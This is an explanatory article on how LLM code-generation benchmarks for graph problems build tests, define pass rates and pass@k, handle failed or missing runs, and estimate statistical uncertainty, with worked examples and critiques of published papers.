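Random inputs are easy to generate and can be very large, but they seldom have the structures that make wrong programs fail. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* that tests for a graph problem should include chains, trees and stars as well as graphs of different sizes. A chain is a tree whose nodes form a single line, and a star is a tree in which one node has an edge to each of the others. A generator that picks uniformly among all trees on 20 numbered nodes would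 produce a chain only about once in 215,000 tries.

Chains matter because they make a recursive search go as deep as possible. By default, Python stops a function once it has called itself about 1,000 levels deep. A recursive depth-first search therefore crashes on a chain of 2,000 nodes, although it may handle a random graph of the same size. The largest graph in GraphEval36K has 200 nodes, which is too few to reveal this failure.

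Exhaustive testing runs a program on every possible input up to a certain size. It is good at finding mistakes in unusual small cases, but it can stop just short of a bug. The shortest-cycle program is right on every graph of up to five nodes. To fail on a graph with a triangle, each corner of the triangle must have a first-listed neighbour outside it. No two corners can have the same one, because that would create another triangle that the program would find. The graph therefore needs at least three more nodes, which makes six. (With five nodes and no triangle, the only possible odd cycle is a ring of all five, and the program gets that right.)

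Testing the program on all 1,024 graphs with five numbered nodes would reveal no errors, but testing it on all 32,768 graphs with six would. There are 2,097,152 graphs with seven nodes, so exhaustive testing can't go much further.

Adversarial inputs target a likely mistake. For example, a long chain can push a recursive program past its depth limit, and a graph in which the path with the fewest edges is longer than a detour can expose a program that ignores weights. Some adversarial inputs are designed only to make a slow algorithm exceed the time limit.

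Zhou and colleagues combine exhaustive small inputs, large random or extreme inputs, and inputs designed to cause timeouts. They measured how much each kind contributes using 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 programs written by language models for each problem. The full suite accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs. Without the exhaustive inputs it accepted 1.7%, without the random and extreme ones 1.6%, and without the timeout ones 1.4%. The margins of error are about 0.2 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence about which kind is most useful. Any two kinds caught almost everything that all three did, which suggests that they overlap considerably.

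### Writing tests against a particular program

CodeHacker, a system by Shi and colleagues, writes tests to break one specific program. A language model reads the program, proposes a possible weakness and checks for it with a small experiment. To check whether the program fails on disconnected graphs, for example, it might run the program on two isolated nodes. It then writes code that generates a full-sized test. The attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the reference solution passes and the target program fails.

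An attacker reading GPT-4o's shortest-cycle program could notice that it stops too early and build a graph that contains a triangle but where each search finds a longer cycle first. Random generation would produce such a graph only by chance.

The targets were programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but that the official contest judges had rejected. DeepSeek V3.2 found inputs that broke 64.8% of them, and 23.8% with its reasoning mode turned off. Adding the inputs from successful attacks to CodeContests+ raised its true negative rate, the share of wrong programs that its tests reject, from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with a single correct output, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems that need a custom checker.

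These gains probably overstate how well the new tests would catch errors in other programs. The system wrote the tests to break particular programs from this collection, and Shi and colleagues don't describe measuring the TNR on a separate set of wrong programs. The TPR fell from 96.6% to 96.4% on the problems with custom checkers, which Shi and colleagues attribute to hidden bugs in programs that the official judges had accepted. That is plausible, since people checked 600 of the attacks and found all of them valid, but some of the rejected programs may have been correct.

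Scores changed much less for new programs written by language models. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt, before and after Shi and colleagues added the new tests. The last column is the drop divided by the share of programs that failed the stricter tests.

| Model | Original tests | With new tests | Failing programs that the original tests had accepted |
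|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.7% |

The assumption that all models' errors are equally easy to catch doesn't quite hold here. Qwen lost the most points, but mainly because it wrote more wrong programs. A wrong program by any of the three reasoning models was more likely to have passed the original tests than one by either of the other two, as one would expect if stronger models make subtler mistakes, though the differences are small. GPT-5 mini also overtook Gemini, which Shi and colleagues present as evidence that GPT-5 mini is more robust. The two models were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, so the change in order could easily be chance.

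### Choosing which wrong programs to count

A suite's TNR depends on the wrong programs used to measure it. If most of them contain the same obvious mistake, a single test that catches it will reject most of the collection. Luo and colleagues built TC-Bench to avoid this. They record each wrong program as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each official test that it fails. Here is how four wrong programs for the shortest-cycle problem would look:

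| Program | Triangle with a tail | Square | Six-node graph | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns 3 whenever there is a cycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns 0 instead of −1 for acyclic graphs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always returns 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the two above it, so it adds no new pattern of failure. The table has rank 3, meaning that all its rows can be produced by adding and subtracting three of them. The rank also means that no more than three tests are needed to catch every program in the table. The square, the six-node graph and the tree are enough, while the triangle with a tail catches no programs.

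Luo and colleagues first discard wrong programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any suite would catch them. For each real problem, they then keep as many of the remaining wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones whose failures overlap as little as possible. This leaves 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started with.

They then asked 13 language models to generate tests by five methods. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, caught only 63.0% of the wrong programs. The choice of wrong programs strongly affects this figure. On a sample of 100 problems, another method caught almost all the wrong programs in the full collection, but only slightly more than half of the selected ones.

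To correct a model's score with the formula, a tester would need the TNR for that model's own wrong programs, and neither figure provides it. The full collection contains many easy, repeated errors, which the selection deliberately leaves out. The selection also depends on the official tests, since a mistake that none of them exposes does not affect the table. Luo and colleagues found signs of such gaps. Some programs whose only failures on the official tests were wrong answers crashed or ran out of time on the generated ones.

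### Proofs instead of tests

Even a good test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, and a model may fit its program to tests it already knows. The alternative is to prove that a program is correct for every valid input. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, with 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. The programs are written in Rust, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs.

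A proof needs a formal specification, which has two parts. The precondition describes the valid inputs, and the postcondition describes the correct outputs. For the shortest-cycle problem, the precondition would say that the graph has no repeated edges and no edge from a node to itself. The postcondition would allow two kinds of result:

- the program returns −1, and the graph has no cycle
- the program returns $r$, the graph has a cycle of length $r$, and it has no shorter cycle

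Nobody could prove that GPT-4o's program meets this specification, because it returns 4 on the six-node graph, which has a shorter cycle. But if the specification omitted the words "and it has no shorter cycle", that result would be acceptable, since 1–5–2–4 is a cycle of length 4. A proof that the program met this weaker specification would therefore not rule out the error.

VeriContest itself contained mistakes of this kind. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The first version of the specification accepted outputs such as −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues found the error by running the postcondition on deliberately wrong outputs, a method that exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in total. Testing was therefore still necessary, but for the specifications instead of the programs.

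Formal specifications can also improve ordinary tests. For each problem, Xie and colleagues had a language model write a program that generates test inputs, and required a proof that every generated input satisfies the precondition. If the precondition is correct, the proof rules out invalid inputs, whereas an ordinary validator only filters out the ones it detects.

Models were much worse at writing proofs than programs. In single attempts, GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, wrote a program that passed all the tests for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When given both a correct program and its specification, it completed the proof for only 13.8%. It produced all three parts from the problem statement for 6.8%. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate for proofs rose to 48.5% when it could revise each one up to ten times using the error messages from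 Verus. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better.

For now, a benchmark that scored only complete, proved programs would mostly measure skill at writing proofs. It would also leave out some standard graph problems. Xie and colleagues excluded tasks that need a priority queue, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, because the part of Rust that Verus supports doesn't include it. Fast versions of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm depend on a priority queue.

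## How results are added up into a pass rate

The grader records a pass or failure for each program on each graph. Researchers combine these results into a single percentage in several ways, and they call most of the resulting percentages a "pass rate".

### Counting graphs and counting problems

Suppose a model writes one program for each of $P$ problems, and problem $p$ has $C_p$ test cases. Let $x_{p,c}$ be 1 if the program passes case $c$ and 0 if it fails. The test-case pass rate is the share of all cases that the programs pass:

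$$T = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{c} x_{p,c}}{\sum_{p} C_p}$$

The all-tests pass rate is the share of problems for which the program passes every case:

$$A = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\prod_{c} x_{p,c}$$

The product is 1 only if every $x_{p,c}$ is 1, so one failed graph costs the model the whole problem.

Take two models and four problems with 100 test cases each:

| Cases passed on the four problems | Test-case pass rate | All-tests pass rate |
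|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75% | 0% |

One model has solved three problems and the other has solved none, but their test-case pass rates are the same.

If every problem has the same number of cases, and the failing programs pass an average share $r$ of theirs, then

$$T = A + (1 - A)\,r.$$

Even useless programs can have a high $r$. If the right answer is "yes" for half of the graphs, a program that always prints "yes" passes half of the tests. GPT-4o's faulty shortest-cycle program would probably pass the tests on nearly all of GraphEval36K's graphs, so its $r$ would be close to 1.

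*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from real software. A coding agent attempted five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in public code projects. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task. By the formula, its four failed attempts passed 75% of their tests on average. Five tasks from a single project are too few to show how large the gap usually is.

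*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) defined both rates, calling them "test case average" and "strict accuracy". Models at the time solved so few problems completely that strict accuracy could hide real progress, and the paper suggested that later work might drop the more lenient test case average once models improved. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) already avoided it. The original reason for using it mostly no longer applies, now that a model like GPT-5.5 can write a passing program for nearly every problem in VeriContest.

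The test-case pass rate does have the advantage of being much less sensitive than the all-tests rate to mistakes in the answer key. GraphEval36K has about 920 test cases per problem. If a random 0.1% of the stored answers were wrong, a correct program would pass 99.9% of the cases on average, but its chance of passing all of them would be only $0.999^{920} \approx 40\%$. An all-tests rate over hundreds of graphs is therefore reliable only if the answer key is almost perfect.

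A tester also has to decide how much each problem counts. The formula for $T$ gives every graph the same weight, so problems with more graphs count for more. The APPS version first computes the share passed within each problem and then averages over problems:

$$T' = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{C_p}\sum_{c} x_{p,c}$$

GraphEval36K averages 670 graphs per directed problem and 1,175 per undirected one. A model that passed every undirected case and no directed case would have $T = 63.7\%$ but $T' = 50\%$. Wu and colleagues mostly report separate rates for directed and undirected graphs, so the choice between $T$ and $T'$ would matter mainly for an overall score.

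### One name, several quantities

Wu and colleagues use "passing rate" in two senses. They say that the code either solves a "problem instance" or doesn't. But in an experiment with six problems and 6,000 graphs, they report a passing rate of 0.37% for Gemini Pro on path finding. If the rate counted whole problems, the lowest value above zero would be one in six, or 16.7%, so 0.37% must be a share of graphs, roughly one in 270. The two statements are consistent only if an "instance" is one problem run on one graph.

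Wu and colleagues do count whole problems in their results from the LeetCode website. GPT-3.5 passed none of nine hard problems at first, and 11.11% of them, or one problem, when the prompt told it to break the problem into parts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each went from three problems to six. Wu and colleagues also report that, without that instruction, these two models passed 50% of the hard directed problems and 20% of the hard undirected ones, which can only mean two out of four and one out of five.

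In the same paper, GPT-4o has a passing rate of 99% on small-world, Erdős–Rényi and power-law graphs, compared with its 33.3% on LeetCode's hard problems. Part of this difference may come from counting graphs in one case and problems in the other. The problems differ too, so we can't tell from these figures how large that part is.

ProGraph's pass rate measures how many programs run, and its accuracy measures how many answers are correct. Li and colleagues say that accuracy can never exceed the pass rate, which is guaranteed only if both are shares of all the problems. Their description of accuracy as "the ratio of correct answers from the executable code" could otherwise suggest that it leaves out the programs that crashed.

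On the 312 problems in basic graph theory, Claude 3 Haiku had a pass rate of 52.9% and an accuracy of 31.6%. About 165 of its programs ran, and those programs earned about 60% of the points available to them. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher pass rate than GPT-4o (72.4% versus 69.9%) but a lower accuracy (42.1% versus 48.1%).

Accuracy in ProGraph includes some credit that doesn't depend on a correct answer. Most questions are scored 0 or 1, but for tasks such as drawing a graph, the score depends on which library functions the program calls. A program that calls two of three key functions gets two thirds of a point, whether or not the drawing is right.

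### Several attempts at each problem

All these rates use one program per problem. But a model normally picks each token partly at random, so a second attempt may produce a different program. The measure pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests.

The obvious way to measure it is to generate $k$ programs for each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. Chen and colleagues, who used pass@k to test OpenAI's early code model Codex, pointed out that this gives noisy results. They instead generated a larger number of programs, $n$, for each problem and counted the number that passed, $c$. The estimate for one problem is then

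$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all problems. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ programs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these choices contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice of $k$ programs contains no correct one.

If 3 out of 10 programs pass, then

$$\text{pass@}1 = 1 - \frac{7}{10} = 0.30, \qquad \text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.92.$$

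Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler formula $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$, which gives 0.83 for $k = 5$, is biased. Suppose each of a model's programs has a 30% chance of being correct, so that the true pass@5 is 83%. If a tester samples five programs, the simpler formula's estimate will average only 69%, while the estimate from the formula with binomials will average 83%.

For $k = 1$, the formula reduces to $c/n$, so the all-tests pass rate from one program per problem estimates pass@1 with $n = 1$. GraphGym's scores also come from one reply per prompt. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero. Their results can't be converted into pass@5, because that would require several different programs for each prompt.

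Raising $k$ mostly changes the scores on hard problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex program had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing, respectively. The other values in the table follow from these probabilities.

| Chance for one program | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
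| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The model is the same in every column.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can find a correct program among the hundred. Chen and colleagues describe pass@$k$ as the best of $k$ samples, picked by an oracle that knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of their problems with one program per problem and 77.5% with the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when they picked the program with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests.

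The best temperature also depends on $k$. For one small model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which are more likely to include a correct one. Pass@k scores are therefore hard to compare when their temperatures aren't reported.

### Objections to pass@k

Recent papers disagree about what pass@k is good for. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, defends it as a test of whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all. This use makes sense in research on training, where researchers want to know whether a method has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. Pass@1 is more relevant to someone who will run a single program. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025)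 similarly recommends pass@1 for tools that offer one suggestion and higher values of $k$ for measuring what a model can do in several attempts.

#### Reliability

The main objection to pass@k is that it rewards a model for succeeding occasionally. For example, model A might always solve one half of the problems and never the other, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each problem.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
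|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| All five programs correct | 50% | 3% |
| Problems solved at least 90% of the time | 50% | 0% |

Model B is better for a user who can test five programs and keep the one that works. Model A's successes are predictable, which helps a user who needs to rely on the first program.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares several alternatives. One is the chance that all $k$ programs are correct, which the paper calls Pass-hat@k:

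$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Another, G-Pass@k, requires at least a share $\tau$ of the $k$ programs to be correct. With $m = \lceil \tau k \rceil$, the smallest whole number that is at least $\tau k$, it is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 3 out of 10 programs are correct and five of the ten are drawn at random ($k = 5$), the chance of drawing at least one correct program is 92%, the chance of drawing at least three is 8%, and the chance of drawing five is zero.

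*Beyond Pass@k* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Jiang and colleagues but not its authors, proposes reporting a whole curve. Cover@τ is the share of problems that the model solves with probability at least $\tau$, as in the last row of the table, where $\tau$ is 0.9. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

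For $k = 1$, all thresholds have equal weight. For $k = 100$, about 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score depends mainly on whether the model ever solves a problem. As $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

The curve contains more information than pass@k, but you need many programs per problem to estimate it. Ten programs are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 95%.

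#### Guessing and noise

A large $k$ also gives a model more chances to be right by luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32 for this reason. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results, because a model can cover a small set of options by guessing. On a yes-or-no question about one graph, random guessing has a pass@5 of 97%. Lucky guessing is a serious problem for text tests but a minor one for coding tests, where the same program has to be right on hundreds of graphs.

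*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@$k$ estimates are unstable, especially when $k$ is close to $n$. If $k = n$, each problem contributes either 0 or 1, and one lucky program can turn a 0 into a 1. The paper proposes Bayesian estimates, which start from an assumption about the success rate, update it with the results, and include a measure of uncertainty. The simplest version assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely, so 3 passes out of 10 give an estimate of $(3+1)/(10+2) \approx 0.33$. If every problem has the same number of attempts, averaging these estimates ranks models in the same order as pass@1, so the benefit is knowing how far to trust that ranking.

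#### Test cases mistaken for attempts

Jiang and colleagues criticize a mistake in using the formula. They report that implementations have set $n$ to the number of tests and $c$ to the number of tests that one program passes. A program that passes 4 out of 10 tests then gets

$$1 - \frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} \approx 0.976$$

for pass@5, although it is wrong. A program that passes 2 out of 5 gets a perfect score, because any choice of five tests includes the two it passes. The formula assumes separate attempts at the problem, and the tests of one program are not separate attempts.

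This would make a graph benchmark meaningless. With 920 graphs per problem, a program that failed on half of them would have a "pass@5" of about 97%. In a simulation with three artificial agents, the mistaken calculation averaged 0.97 and the correct one 0.04. Jiang and colleagues call the mistake current practice, but they demonstrate it in their own evaluation framework and don't count how many published benchmarks contain it.

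Their replacement, reliability@k, is the original formula with $n$ as the number of full attempts and $c$ as the number that succeed completely. The new name is misleading. They present the metric as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but that is true only for $k = 1$. For $k = 5$, it is still the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

### Runs without an answer

Some runs leave the grader with nothing to compare. The program may crash or run out of time, or the prompt may be too long for the model. Suppose that $R$ of $N$ runs are correct and $E$ end without a usable answer. The strict score counts these $E$ runs as wrong, and the lenient score leaves them out:

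$$\text{strict} = \frac{R}{N}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{R}{N - E}$$

Wang and colleagues report both scores for GraphGym but use the strict one in their main results. For programs that read the graph from a file, the choice of score almost completely changes the conclusion about large graphs.

#### The missing graphs in GraphGym

GraphGym plans 404 runs per model at each graph size, two for each task, but some of the larger graphs don't exist. The table shows the number of missing runs next to DeepSeek-V3.2's scores.

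| Nodes | Tasks with a graph | Runs without a graph | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 202 | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 100 | 193 | 18 | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 186 | 32 | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 168 | 50.2% | 86.0% |

The missing graphs explain the fall to 50.2% better than the timeouts that Wang and colleagues blame. At all four graph sizes, o4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B each have exactly as many failed runs as there are runs without a graph. The models differ greatly in ability, scoring from 37.4% to 85.9% on the smallest graphs, so their programs are extremely unlikely to have timed out equally often at every size.

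The text mode gives further evidence. No program runs in that mode, so none can time out, but every model still has at least 18 failures at 100 nodes and at least 169 at 10,000.

This explanation can also fit the few models with far fewer than 168 failures at 10,000 nodes, because they appear to have had fewer runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, for example, has only 107 failures, but its strict score of 49.5% and lenient score of 81.3% are consistent with that count only if it had about 273 runs in total, not 404. Its failures are then 39% of its runs. The same calculation gives between 39% and 42% for all 15 models, close to the missing graphs' 41.6% share of the planned runs.

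Wang and colleagues also give two different error counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 at this size. Their table of all models lists 167 failures, while a separate breakdown classes 43.0% of the model's 404 runs (174) as errors, nearly all of them timeouts. Even if 174 is right, missing graphs would explain 168 of them, leaving about six real failures. Many timeouts probably did occur, but in the code that generated the graphs, which had a ten-minute limit.

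The average strict score of the 15 models falls from 72.7% at 10 nodes to 43.6% at 10,000. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping about 60% of the small-graph performance, but that figure is close to the 58% of tasks that have a 10,000-node graph. The average lenient score rises slightly, from 72.7% to 74.2%.

#### What remains unknown about size

The lenient scores don't prove that graph size has no effect, because the tasks at 10,000 nodes are a selection from those at 10 nodes, and Wang and colleagues call the selected tasks slightly easier. If they are, a model should score higher on them, and that gain could offset a real drop caused by the larger graphs.

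DeepSeek-V3.2's scores set rough limits on how much its pass rate changed on the same tasks as the graphs grew. It scored 87.3% on all 202 tasks at 10 nodes and 86.0% on the surviving 118 at 10,000. If it solved all 118 of those tasks at 10 nodes, its score on them fell by 14 percentage points. If it instead solved all 84 of the other tasks at 10 nodes, it solved only 78% of the 118, and its score on them then rose by about 8 points. Even the largest possible fall is much smaller than the reported 37 points.

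Wang and colleagues could settle the question for the 118 tasks by publishing the scores on them at all four sizes. Nobody knows how the models would do on the other 84 tasks with graphs of 10,000 nodes.

#### When to count a failure

A run without a graph should not count for or against any model, since no program could have passed it. A crash, a syntax error or an endless loop in the model's program should count as wrong, because a user would get no answer. If the model's provider has an outage, the tester should repeat the run.

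A prompt that exceeds the model's limit is a failure if the question is whether the model can handle a large graph in its prompt, but it provides no evidence about the model's choice of algorithm. With 10,000-node graphs in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a strict score of 11.0% and a lenient score of 52.4%. Leaving out only the runs without a graph would give about 19%, which is the best estimate of how often the model succeeds when given such a graph.

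The lenient score can also rest on very few runs. Qwen3-32B scored 87.5% on this measure at 10,000 nodes, higher than its 84.2% at 10 nodes. The published figures are consistent with 21 correct answers out of 24 that the grader could check, with 323 runs left out. Prompts that fit within the limit tend to contain graphs with fewer edges, so those 24 were probably easier than average.

Lenient scores can therefore reverse a comparison between models. On the same large graphs, o4-mini scored below Qwen3-32B under lenient scoring (80.7% against 87.5%) but above it under strict scoring (27.2% against 6.1%). To compare how well the two models choose algorithms, a tester would need to score both on the same set of graphs, all within both models' limits.

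## How much of a pass rate is chance

A model's pass rate would have been different if the tester had picked other problems, or if the model had happened to write other programs. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a share $p$ of $N$ independent results, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a pass rate of 70% on the 36,900 test cases of GraphEval36K, the standard error works out to 0.24 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the score would seem to be accurate to within half a percentage point.

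The pass rate is much less accurate than that, because the 36,900 results are not independent. They come from 40 programs, each run on about 922 graphs. A program with the wrong algorithm tends to fail on hundreds of graphs, and one with the right algorithm tends to pass on all of them.

### The effective sample size

The intra-problem correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly the results for one problem go together. It is 0 if a pass on one graph says nothing about the next graph, and 1 if every program passes either all of its graphs or none. With $m$ graphs per problem, the variance of the pass rate is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

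$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{D}$$

For $m = 922$ and $\rho = 0.8$, $D$ is about 738, and the 36,900 results contain as much information as 50 independent ones.

| ρ | Effective number of results | Standard error at a 70% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,900 | 0.24 points |
| 0.2 | 199 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 80 | 5.1 points |
| 0.8 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2 points |

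The 0.8 is an assumption, since calculating $\rho$ requires each program's results. But some published figures suggest a high value. In an experiment with six of the problems, Wu and colleagues report that four models passed 100%, 100%, 33.33% and 66.67% of the power-law graphs. We would expect these rates if each model had three programs and each program passed all of its graphs or none. Other rates in the same experiment, such as GPT-4's 80.25% on path finding, show that some programs passed only some of their tests, so $\rho$ is probably below 1.

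Adding graphs to each problem barely makes the score more precise. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches 50 here, the number of problems divided by $\rho$, and ten graphs per problem would already give 49. The other 900 or so are still useful for catching rare bugs.

### Problems, programs and wording

A pass rate depends on which problems the tester chose, which program the model happened to write for each, and how the tester worded the prompt. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. (Wang is not one of the researchers behind GraphGym.) Let $A$ be a model's score on problem $x$ with a randomly sampled program $\epsilon$. Then

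$$\text{Var}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term is large if some problems are much harder than others, and the second is large if the model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next. Sampling more programs per problem shrinks only the second term.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6. On a benchmark of 40 such problems, the standard error would be 7.9 points with one program per problem and 5.0 points with ten, and it could not fall below 4.6 points however many programs were sampled.

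The first term matters for a claim about reasoning on graph problems in general, but not for a claim about how a model does on these 40 problems. Miller's method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Wu and colleagues chose their problems by keyword and difficulty, so the pool is at best LeetCode problems of a similar kind.

#### Variation between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect of sampling by running coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It covered three models, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures. The best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one set of tools. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5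 points.

With the same randomness per task, the pass rate on a benchmark of 40 problems would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points. A model that writes a single short program may vary less than an agent, because an agent takes many steps and each one can change what it does next.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points, a tester needs to run each agent about nine times, and for an improvement of 1 point, 36 times. These numbers cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so a claim about other tasks would also have to account for variation between tasks.

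#### Temperature zero

A model can write different programs from the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting GraphGym uses, although it should then choose the most probable token every time. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, Qwen3-32B's pass rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on how many other requests the computer processes in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

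*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under different hardware settings, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, making "have" the more likely word. The researchers then tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, changing only the number of graphics processors and the batch size. On medium-difficulty problems, the score ranged from 27.2% to 32.0% with a common 16-bit number format, but only from 30.1% to 30.6% with a more precise 32-bit format.

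Even if temperature zero removed the variation between runs, it wouldn't necessarily make the score a better estimate. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature. The score is therefore just as uncertain as before, and repeating the test no longer reduces that uncertainty.

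#### Wording

Rewording a problem can also change the result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 LiveCodeBench cases in which a reworded prompt turned a small Qwen model's wrong program into a correct one. In some, renaming a variable, such as `s` to `seq`, seemed to stop the model from recalling a wrong solution it had memorised. In five, rewording the description of the input made the model write better code for reading it. Three of the improvements had no identifiable cause and may have been luck. The study included only cases that improved, so it doesn't show whether rewording raises or lowers scores on average.

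Flawed descriptions have a clearer effect. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) reports that Larbi and colleagues found ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20 to 40%. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that even typos and synonyms change the code a model writes. But it measured how similar the programs were, which doesn't show whether pass rates changed, because two very different programs can both be correct.

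A tester can reduce this variation by wording each problem in several ways and averaging the results, but this doesn't increase the number of problems. In GraphGym, for instance, a model that fails on one of a task's two descriptions will often fail on the other.

### Error bars that allow for clustering

Researchers can calculate a correct standard error without first estimating $\rho$. In the notation of the previous section, $x_{p,c}$ is 1 if the program for problem $p$ passes case $c$, and $T$ is the overall pass rate. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends is equivalent to

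$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_p \Big(\sum_c (x_{p,c} - T)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum is how many more or fewer cases a program passes than average. Because the formula adds up all the cases for a problem before squaring, it accounts for cases that tend to fail together. If every problem has the same number of graphs, this is equivalent to calculating one pass rate per problem and treating those 40 rates as the data.

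Miller compared the clustered standard error with the simple one on existing tests of other kinds. On DROP, which asks about 16 questions on each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. These ratios imply that $\rho$ is roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.3 for MGSM. In both tests the model answers each question separately, whereas in GraphEval36K a single program produces all the answers to a problem, so $\rho$ is probably higher. If $\rho$ were 0.8, the ratio for GraphEval36K would be $\sqrt{738} \approx 27$.

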